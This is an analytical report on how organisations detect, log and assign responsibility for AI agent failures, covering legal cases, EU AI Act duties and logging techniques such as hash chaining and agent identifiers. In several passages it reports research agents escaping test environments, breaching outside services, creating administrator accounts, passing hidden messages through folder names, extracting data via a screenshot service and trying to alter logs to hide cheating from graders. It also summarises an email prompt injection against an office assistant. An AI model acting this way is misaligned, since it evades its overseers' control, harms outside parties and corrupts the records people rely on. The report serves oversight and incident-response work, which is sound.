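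Ordinary software can fail just as silently. In February 2026, OpenAI learned from customer complaints that some customers' audit logs, the records of who did what in their accounts, were no longer being saved because of a missing setting. It had no alert for a fall in the number of logs. Engineers then fixed the fault in 2 hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI's description of the cause doesn't mention an agent, so the SaaStr case is better evidence about neglected software than about agents. Agents add a further problem because they give plausible answers that keep people from looking for failures.

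### How typical OpenAI's failures are

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during research tests that had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. The agents were trying to solve hacking problems, some of which may have been impossible. OpenAI's retrospective test suggests that the chain-of-thought monitors would have raised the alarm, but they weren't running. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A company that uses an agent to answer customers' emails should therefore expect far fewer break-ins.

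A small organization might be worse than a large one at noticing its agents' failures. OpenAI had a security team on call, outside investigators and around 100 people involved in some way in understanding the Hugging Face breach. It also had the transcripts and enough computing power to search billions of runs. A dental practice with a booking agent has none of this. If the agent drops one appointment in 200 without alerting anyone, the receptionist may assume the patients forgot and never learn otherwise.

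A smaller organization has some advantages. It runs fewer agents on simpler tasks, and the person who set up the agent may sit next to the people who deal with its results. OpenAI's main problem in June and July was that different groups each knew only part of what had happened. In a practice with six staff, whoever noticed the first missing appointment would probably tell everyone else the same day.

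These cases also don't include a comparison with people doing the same work. A human security researcher might have broken into a portal too, but OpenAI couldn't have had thousands of researchers working on the same tests day and night. Using so many agents probably caused more failures and made them harder to follow, but the saved transcripts made them easier to reconstruct.

### Why incident counts can't give a detection rate

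Published incidents show at best how many failures an organization caught, not how many it missed. If one company caught 24 of 30 failures and another caught 24 of 240, both would report 24 incidents, although the first detected 80% of its failures and the second 10%.

An organization's count of agent failures can rise because it is getting better at noticing them. OpenAI's total grew through September 2026 because its staff were searching old logs. Many of the failures were months old, and a company that never searched would have reported none.

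Even known failures are difficult to count. METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, which sent some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. This could reasonably count as one incident or as 700. The breach appears at least three times in the OECD's public collection of AI incidents. Two July entries are titled *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). An August entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), combines the breach with cases from Meta and Anthropic. Someone who counted entries would count one breach as three incidents and several companies' failures as one.

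Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many failures a company has missed. Suppose outside researchers find ten failures, four of which the company had already found. That suggests the company catches about 40% of its failures. If it has found 24 in total, there were probably around 60. With a sample of only ten, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

The estimate also assumes that the ten failures outsiders found are typical of the rest. They usually won't be, because outsiders find failures that leave public traces. And the researchers would need to know what the company had found privately, not just what it had announced. Judging by its public announcements, OpenAI missed the German wiki failure, but if its employees' account is right, the company had caught it.

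## Who answers for a failure nobody saw

OpenAI apologized for its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, although nobody at the company had asked for it and nobody there found out for weeks. It is much harder to say which person at OpenAI should have noticed.

Someone is accountable for a decision if we can identify who must explain it, to whom, and with what consequence. Suppose the retailer's refund agent refunds a customer for a television the customer never returned. The head of customer support is accountable for that refund if she has to explain the loss to the finance director, who can take the agent away from her.

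The agent, a software update or a customer's lie can be causally responsible for a failure, while legal responsibility falls on whoever must pay compensation or a penalty. A company can be legally responsible even if nobody inside it is accountable. It pays the claim out of a general budget, and nobody has to explain what went wrong. This affects whether the company notices failures, because people who expect to explain a result have a reason to look at it first.

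### How organizations lose track of who is responsible

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. An AI agent adds more contributors. One company trains the model, another builds the agent, the IT department connects it to the payment system, a manager writes its instructions and a clerk approves what it does. Each can truthfully say that the others did most of the work. Thompson still wanted individuals to answer for their own contributions.

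General Motors had trouble establishing who was responsible for failures even without AI agents. Valukas's report on the ignition switch described the "GM salute", in which employees crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that a problem belonged to someone else. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, argue that companies are repeating this with AI. In their account, security, legal, compliance and personnel departments are each responsible for part of the governance, so nobody is responsible for enforcement.

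Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, though that person may have had little control over the technology. A reviewer in a responsibility vacuum, who approves hundreds of decisions she has no time to understand, could easily be blamed this way.

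In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Police concluded that she could have avoided the crash by watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame, but Uber had assigned her to monitor an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

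Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more than the machine. That supports Elish's idea, at least for cars and for members of the public with no stake in the outcome.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns as it operates, its makers and users may be unable to do either, so he thought it would be unfair to hold them responsible. He called this the responsibility gap.

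Critics reply that people create the gap by choosing to tolerate it. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for such machines depends on the arrangements people make as they develop them, not on the technology. Daniel Tigard (2021) denied that there is a gap at all. The critics' argument is especially easy to make about deployers. A company that can't predict what its agent will do still decided to give it access to the bank account, and can explain that decision. Similarly, a dog's owner has to answer for a bite even though they can't predict everything the dog will do.

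I think the critics are right about organizations. Matthias's argument is stronger for an individual employee, who may have had no say in whether to use the agent and no way to understand it.

### Owners who look and owners who hide

An agent without an owner can fail unnoticed for a long time. Nobody at SaaStr was responsible for checking the agent that went stale, and it took four months for anyone to notice. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in companies that are rapidly adding agents. Some of these companies had created thousands of agents, often through tools that let non-technical staff build their own. The interviewees feared agents that kept setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. Almost all of them wanted a register of which agents exist and who owns each one. Elsayed and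 Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and ten interviews can't show how often ownerless agents fail.

But an owner who expects blame has a reason to keep quiet. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. A common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them.

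People may report far more of their mistakes when they don't fear punishment. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially and without penalty. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Many of the new reports may have concerned minor events, so the increase doesn't show how many serious mistakes controllers had previously hidden. The US equivalent, which NASA runs, offers no protection for crimes or deliberate violations.

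Some invented figures show how the two effects combine. Suppose that when an agent has no owner, staff see 20% of its failures and report 90% of those, so managers hear of 18%. An owner sees 80% but reports only 40% of those because she fears for her job, so managers hear of 32%. If she can report safely and reports 90%, they hear of 72%. In this example, managers hear of more failures with a frightened owner than with no owner, as long as she reports more than 22.5% of what she sees.

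Employees might report an agent's mistake more readily than a colleague's, because reporting it doesn't get a colleague into trouble. That advantage disappears if the company blames whoever approved the agent's work.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada once tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but didn't get the refund.

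In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Nobody had to show that an employee knew about the mistake or understood the chatbot, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a simpler case than an agent that moves money.

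The tribunal's ruling on liability came too late to help Air Canada notice the failure, which a persistent customer had exposed a year earlier. Moffatt first applied for the refund on 17 November 2022 and sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later an employee admitted that the words were misleading and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

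### Workday and the employers who use it

*Mobley v. Workday* raises the harder problem of dividing responsibility between a vendor and its customers. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replies that the employers made the decisions.

A federal court in California allowed the claims to proceed in July 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. Employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The law firm Maynard Nexsen explains that such an agent counts as an employer under the main federal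 discrimination laws.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age claim, for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

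Workday's filings also suggest why such a failure would be hard to notice. The company argues that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. There may have been no discrimination, but if there was, an applicant couldn't have recognized it from a rejection, and an employer couldn't have found it in records without ages.

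Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that employers in Connecticut haven't been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

### What directors have to know

Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, comes closest to requiring that a company be able to notice its failures. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. Shareholders can sue directors who made no such effort, or who set up a system and then consciously ignored it. They rarely win, because they must prove bad faith rather than carelessness.

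*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that the duty has some force. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the company's compliance with food regulations didn't show that the board was monitoring safety.

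A bank that lets agents approve most of its loans might need a similar way to tell directors about unlawful refusals. But Delaware's courts are less willing to blame directors for ordinary business risks. In 2022, one of them dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, even though the board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years.

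The duty also concerns the effort directors make, not the accuracy of what they are told. A board that receives a quarterly slide reading "100% of changes tested" has a reporting system. If the figure comes from agents that never ran the tests, the directors have probably met their legal duty even though they don't know about the failure.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act sets more specific duties for deployers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring but not an ordinary refund agent. Under *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. They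 must also keep some logs.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what should prompt them to intervene and whom they should tell. These details would help distinguish a real overseer from a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

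Deployers don't have to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers | February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| Monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
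| Oversee, monitor, suspend and report | Deployers of high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same | Deployers of high-risk systems covered by product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Providers' reporting duties did start on schedule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. It isn't clear how much these duties can achieve before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

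The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the aims of incident reporting. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two in certain other grave cases. But these deadlines start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company doesn't have to report a failure it never notices.

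The Act didn't cover the Medicare breach. If a similar rule had required OpenAI to report the breach within 15 days of documenting it, Australia would have learned of the breach about two weeks sooner, but OpenAI would have taken just as long to identify it.

### A vendor, a retailer and the person who clicks

Suppose the retailer buys an agent from a vendor to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. A vendor update makes the agent count long career gaps against applicants. It now recommends interviews for 20% of applicants without a gap and 5% of those with one. If 40% of the women and 10% of the men have gaps, the agent recommends interviews for 14% of the women and 18.5% of the men.

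A personnel officer approves the agent's choices of which applicants to invite, in batches of 100. In a batch of 50 women and 50 men, she sees that the agent has invited about seven women and nine men, which looks like chance. Over 6,000 applicants, the agent invites 420 women and 555 men, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

| | Vendor | Retailer | Personnel officer |
|---|---|---|---|
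| Contribution | Wrote the update | Chose the agent and the checking process | Approved each batch |
| Evidence available | The change to the agent, but perhaps not applicants' sex | All 6,000 results | 100 results at a time |
| Likely position in a US lawsuit | Unsettled, and *Mobley* may help decide it | Liable unless it can justify the effect | Usually not personally liable under federal law |
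| Likely position inside the retailer | None | Nobody, unless it has named an owner | First to face questions |

The officer's name is on every decision, but she had the least chance of noticing the problem. The retailer is the easiest to hold legally responsible, and it could have found the problem by adding up its own results. It will probably do so only if somebody has to explain them. Otherwise, it may first hear of the problem from a rejected applicant's lawyer. If the head of personnel must show the board interview rates for men and women every quarter, she should find the difference within months.

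If the retailer were in the EU after December 2027, it would have to give the officer real authority or choose someone else to oversee the agent. The discrimination could also be a serious incident, because the Act's definition covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the time limit for reporting it wouldn't start until someone had added up the results.

The July amendments make some kinds of checking easier. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards, though the amended law explicitly doesn't oblige them to look.

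### Whether liability makes anyone look sooner

The law can usually hold a deployer responsible even if nobody in the organization understood the decision. Air Canada lost its case because it had been careless, and an employer can break US discrimination law without intending to discriminate. So for deployers, the responsibility gap is mostly not a legal one. The vendor's share of liability is less settled, and directors are largely protected from liability unless they acted in bad faith.

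A company pays only for the failures that somebody else discovers, which weakens liability as an incentive to notice them. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers and each loses C$650. If 20 of them claim, the company pays C$13,000 for C$650,000 of harm. A C$50,000 check that prevented all of the harm would be well worth it for the customers, but it would save the company money only if at least 77 of them would otherwise have claimed.

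Looking for old failures can be even less attractive, since the company might uncover the other 980 claims. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged a wider search for incidents, which OpenAI denied. This incentive would lead a cautious lawyer to give that advice.

Researchers have studied the effects of liability for longer in medicine than in AI. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether the threat of malpractice suits improves care, and most of the studies found no link between the two. Admitting errors may cost less than lawyers fear. After the University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors and offering compensation, new claims fell by about a third, although the study that reported this had no comparison group.

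Legislators could weaken the incentive not to look by changing when the clock starts. US health-privacy rules treat an organization as having discovered a data breach on the day reasonable diligence would have revealed it, even if nobody noticed. A similar rule for the screening agent could start the retailer's clock once the totals were clear enough to reveal the problem, even if nobody had calculated them.

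## What unified logging can and cannot reveal

An organization can add up its agents' results only if it can match records across its systems. The retailer's support system might identify a return by ticket number, its payment system by card transaction and its warehouse by the barcode on the parcel. Even if each system keeps excellent logs, nobody can easily compare them. Unified logging means recording agents' actions across systems in one format with shared identifiers, so that people and software can search and join the records.

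Recording more may not help much, as the invented example of the accounts department illustrates. Unified logging could do more to help people recognize a failure, because they could see the refund alongside the warehouse records and notice that the matching record is missing.

### Events, spans and traces

In a unified log, each action becomes an event. When the refund agent pays for the television that never came back, the event might contain these fields:

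| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 09:00:12 |
| Agent | Refund agent 17, version 4.2 |
| Responsible person | Head of customer support |
| Input | Ticket 5521, "I've posted it" |
| Tool call | Pay $600 to the card used for order 8841 |
| Result | Payment accepted |
| Data version | Order record as of 09:00:05 |
| Trace identifier | T-301 |

The version of the data an agent used matters because records change. If a clerk corrects an order the day after the agent acts on it, an investigator who sees only the corrected record may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored what the order said.

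Tracing software usually stores a timed action as a span, which has a start, an end and often a parent (the larger action it belongs to). The spans from one task share a trace identifier and together make up a trace. The trace for this refund might have a 14-second span for the agent's whole run, with shorter spans inside it for reading the ticket, looking up the purchase and sending the money.

Agents also hand work to other agents. Langfuse (2024), which makes tracing software, describes traces in which a subagent's work is nested under the work of the agent that delegated it. If the agents run as separate services, each service has to pass the trace identifier to the next, in a format defined by a web standard called W3C Trace Context. The trace splits wherever a service fails to pass the identifier on. If a task involves five handovers and each passes the identifier on 90% of the time,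 only about 59% of traces stay whole.

### Finding the missing television

Here is a small part of the retailer's log, including a second customer who really did return her television:

| Time | System | Trace | Order | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00 | Support | T-301 | 8841 | Customer reports a return |
| 3 March, 09:00 | Payments | T-301 | 8841 | Agent refunds $600 |
| 3 March, 09:05 | Support | T-302 | 8850 | Customer reports a return |
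| 3 March, 09:05 | Payments | T-302 | 8850 | Agent refunds $600 |
| 6 March, 14:20 | Warehouse | T-377 | 8850 | Worker scans the television |

This query looks for refunds that are more than 14 days old and have no warehouse scan:

```sql
SELECT refund.order_id
FROM events AS refund
WHERE refund.type = 'refund'
  AND refund.time < now() - INTERVAL '14 days'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM events AS scan
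    WHERE scan.type = 'warehouse_scan'
      AND scan.order_id = refund.order_id
  );
```

From 17 March the query returns order 8841, and it can check 10,000 refunds as easily as two. It has to connect the refund to the worker's scan by order number, because the refund's trace ended on 3 March and the scan began a new one with a different trace identifier. A company with perfect traces of every agent still couldn't run this query if its warehouse didn't record order numbers.

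The retailer also has to decide how long to wait for a parcel. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refunds are bad, and 90% of genuine returns reach the warehouse within 7 days, 98% within 14 and 99.9% within 30.

| Days to wait | Genuine returns flagged | Bad refunds flagged | Share of flags that are bad refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 14 | 198 | 100 | 34% |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The retailer can learn of a bad refund after a week if it accepts about ten false alarms for each bad refund it finds, or after a month with almost no false alarms. Either would be a big improvement on waiting for the annual stock count.

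But the query works only if someone thinks to run it. A similarly short query would have exposed Wells Fargo's fee error. Software can also search a log for anything unusual, without a specific question, but it will flag many harmless oddities as well.

The warehouse's scans must also be in the unified log, or the query will flag every refund and be useless. Mismatched event names are a subtler and more dangerous mistake. If the payment system calls the event "refund_paid" and the query searches for "refund", the result is an empty list, which looks as if there are no problems.

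Even a correct query checks only that a package was scanned, so a refund passes the check if the customer sends a box of bricks and a worker scans it without opening it.

### OpenTelemetry's shared field names

The retailer's software comes from several suppliers, so shared names for these fields are more useful than names it invents itself. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common ways for software to record and send such data. Its semantic conventions for generative AI include agreed field names, such as "gen_ai.agent.id", that should mean the same thing in every supplier's records.

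OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the data source and the model. Software must record the type of operation and the model's provider, while most other fields depend on what is available. There is no field for the person responsible or for the version of the data, so the retailer would have to add both.

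Another field records the type of error if an operation ended in one. The refund for the missing television produced no error because the bank accepted the payment. Its span therefore looks the same as a correct refund's, and searching the log for errors would not find it.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that software records the full text of prompts, answers, tool calls and tool results in the log only when someone opts in. This default is sensible because customers' messages often contain personal information. But a company that leaves it unchanged may have a record that its agent used the payment tool, without the order number the query needs or the customer's words the agent misread.

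The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. They were still marked "Development", so field names may change. Wang recommends that companies version and test the set of fields they record. Otherwise, an update to one agent could rename a field and quietly remove that agent from a query's results.

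### Making later edits evident

A log is less useful if an agent or employee can change it afterwards. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that automated graders wouldn't detect their cheating. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used.

Hash chaining makes such edits evident. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. For each log entry e_i, the software computes a code h_i from that entry and the previous code:

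h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

The symbol || means that the software joins the two pieces of text. Each code therefore depends on every entry before it. Suppose someone changes the refund in the second entry from $600 to $60. (Real codes are much longer than these invented ones.)

| Entry | Original code | Code recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ticket opened | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Refund paid | b204 | 19af |
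| 3. Ticket closed | e93d | 5a70 |

An auditor who recomputes the codes will find that they stop matching at the second entry. But someone who controls the whole log could also replace all the later codes. To guard against this, the retailer can send its latest code to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor can then detect changes to any entry logged before the last code was sent, though entries logged since then are still vulnerable.

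Recomputing a long chain takes time, but a related structure called a Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry among a million using about 20 codes.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a hash-chained log that would record each decision to allow or block an agent's action, along with every policy change and override. With this log, a manager who overrode a block couldn't secretly remove the evidence. They haven't tested the proposal in a company.

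Hash chaining protects false entries just as well as true ones. If an agent writes "tests: pass" without running any tests, the chain proves only that nobody has changed those words since.

### Knowing which agent acted

Logs often record an account rather than an agent. At OpenAI, agents turned an internal service into a message board. Many research workloads shared one credential for that service, so the credential alone couldn't identify which agent had taken an action. Some agents also created accounts, and responders removed 22 administrator accounts made this way.

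*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed agent identifiers as a partial solution. An identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which agent it is, and it can link to information about the underlying system and the people responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, extended the idea to individual instances, such as a single conversation with a chatbot. Two copies of the same agent can have different instructions and permissions, so if the retailer finds a bad refund, it needs to know which of its 50 agents paid it and what that agent had been told to do.

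Identifiers are most useful alongside an inventory, a list of the agents that should exist and who owns each one. If the inventory has 50 refund agents and the log has actions from 53, the retailer should find out where the other three came from. An agent that writes nothing to the log won't show up in this comparison. The retailer might still find it by checking which employees are paying for AI services, or which programs on its network connect to those services.

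### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of a failure into problems with the system, such as its training or standing instructions; problems with its context, such as a broken tool or a malicious web page; and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. It recommends keeping evidence of all three for investigators.

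The activity log should contain everything that went into and came out of the model, including its written reasoning. It should also cover the surrounding software, such as filters that check the model's answers. Developers and deployers should keep a history of changes to the system so an investigator can tell whether a recent update introduced a problem. For each tool, they should record what the agent asked it to do, what it returned, any errors, and its state before and after, such as the contents of the basket on a shopping site.

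Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that looks up customers' orders before advising them. Sometimes the order system rejects a lookup because it has received too many requests, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who reads only the conversation might think the agent was careless. If they also had the record of the rejected lookup, they would see that the agent had no order history to work from, and that the company should fix the connection rather than the agent.

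Without such records, even experts may be unable to tell which explanation of a failure is right. In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognized it as malicious and followed it anyway. The two errors might need different fixes.

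Reproducing the failure also requires the exact model version and settings, and everything the agent had in its context. Langfuse points out that two runs starting with the same request can turn out differently because the agent retrieved different documents or had different memories stored.

### How long to keep the logs

Companies delete logs to save money and protect privacy, sometimes before they know anything went wrong. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They would also keep logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

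Thirty days of records would have been too few for OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI traced the agents' first known file on the internal service to 20 April 2026, three months before it connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Records going back only 30 days from 20 July would have begun on 20 June, after the message board had started and agents had first reached the internet.

The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties, like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028. The Act doesn't require companies to use a common format or shared identifiers.

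The words "under their control" could also matter a great deal. If the retailer hires an agent that runs on its vendor's computers, the vendor may have most of the logs. The contract should specify which logs the retailer can see and for how long.

Six months of logs would cover all of SaaStr's failure, which lasted about four months. They would cover only the second half of a typical fraud in ACFE's collection, and less than a third of the period in which Michigan's computer made automatic fraud findings. But under EU data protection law, companies shouldn't keep personal data longer than they need it. One compromise is to delete customers' messages early but keep order numbers, times and results, though an investigator then couldn't see what a customer had written.

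ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, includes a control on recording event logs, at least while a system is in use. ISO and IEC have been developing a separate standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies to keep audit logs for a year, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. It requires them to review the most important logs every day, whereas a company could satisfy the AI Act's six-month rule without anyone reading the logs.

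### OpenAI's monitoring baseline

After the July incident, OpenAI began setting up a common monitoring baseline for its research environments. It covers identity and access, networking, and the control plane (the commands that create or change infrastructure). A consistent record of all three would make it easier to notice, for example, that a new administrator account appeared just before a server started contacting the internet.

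OpenAI is also adding sensors to individual machines, automated probes that test whether its controls work, and tripwires based on deception. A tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate program has reason to use. If anything uses it, staff know there is a problem, even if nobody predicted how the intruder would get in. Tripwires therefore partly avoid the need to think of the right query in advance.

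OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity by default if an alert from the chain-of-thought monitors pages them and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. This may be the more important change for warnings that staff see but don't act on.

OpenAI's technical report describes these changes as plans and work in progress, and gives no results for the baseline. The baseline can't include another company's records, such as Hugging Face's, which contained some of the clearest evidence of the July breach.

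### How much companies record

Most figures on how well companies can see their agents come from firms that sell tools for the purpose. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 285 IT and security staff about their organizations' agents and helped write the questions. Token Security, which sells agent security, did the same for a second Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, of 418 people. Vineet's *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025* reports on a survey of more than 100 security and AI leaders by Akto, another security vendor. LangChain, which sells tracing tools, published *State of Agent Engineering*.

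| Survey | Paid for by | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | Strata Identity | 21% keep a real-time register of agents, and 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Token Security | 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year |
| Vineet, 2025 | Akto | 38% monitor AI traffic from end to end, and 17% continuously monitor interactions between agents |
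| LangChain | LangChain | 89% have some way of observing their agents, and 62% can inspect individual steps |

The security vendors' figures suggest that most organizations can't see much of what their agents do, while LangChain's suggest that most can. Each result suits the company that paid for it, but they could all be roughly right. A company might trace every step of its main customer-service agent, answer yes to LangChain's question, and have no idea that its marketing department runs three agents of its own.

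Links between agents seem to be the weakest point. In a survey by Akto, only 17% of organizations continuously monitored them. If that figure is representative, then in most other organizations one agent could pass a mistake to another without anyone seeing the exchange. But the sample was small, and the survey is about a year old.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% of respondents said they had discovered agents they hadn't known about, so their organizations had noticed these agents. The Alliance's headline says instead that the organizations "have" unknown agents. Of all respondents, 68% were highly confident in their visibility into agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half were highly confident and had also found unknown agents. They may have been overconfident, or they may have felt confident because they had just found the missing agents.

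Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 750 technology leaders and reported that 47% of agents at large British and American firms were not actively monitored. Other accounts of the survey give 47% as the share that were monitored, and Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use 47.1% both ways in the same paper. Roughly half of the agents would be unmonitored either way, but the inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

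### What a full log leaves out

A recorded warning may have no effect if nobody reads it, as with Knight Capital's 97 unread emails. A unified log worsens this problem by placing important entries among millions of routine ones, but it also makes the problem easier to solve because one query or AI monitor can read everything.

A log of actions may also not show their purpose. After OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in early July, agents began sending each other messages by creating folders and using the text as the folder names. A typical log entry would show that an agent had successfully created a folder, which is a normal action. The agents' written reasoning could reveal more, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

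Some actions leave no entry in the log. Wang notes that a gateway, a checkpoint for agents' requests, can record only the requests that pass through it, so it misses any tool that an agent runs locally. It also misses a spreadsheet that a clerk emails to a supplier, or a phone call to the warehouse. In July, OpenAI's agents got data out of Hugging Face by having a public screenshot service turn it into an image, then reading the text from the image. A log on OpenAI's side might show only that an agent had downloaded an image.

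Many companies cut logging costs by keeping a random sample of traces. This works well for measuring how long a typical task takes, but it can ruin a search for missing events. Suppose the retailer keeps a random 10% of its refund traces and, separately, a random 10% of its warehouse traces. Of 10,000 refunds, it keeps about 990 good ones and ten bad ones. It has discarded the warehouse scans for about 891 of those good refunds, so the query flags about 901 refunds, of which only ten are bad. If the retailer instead picks 10% of order numbers and keeps every event for those orders, the query still finds about ten bad refunds, with no false alarms from missing records.

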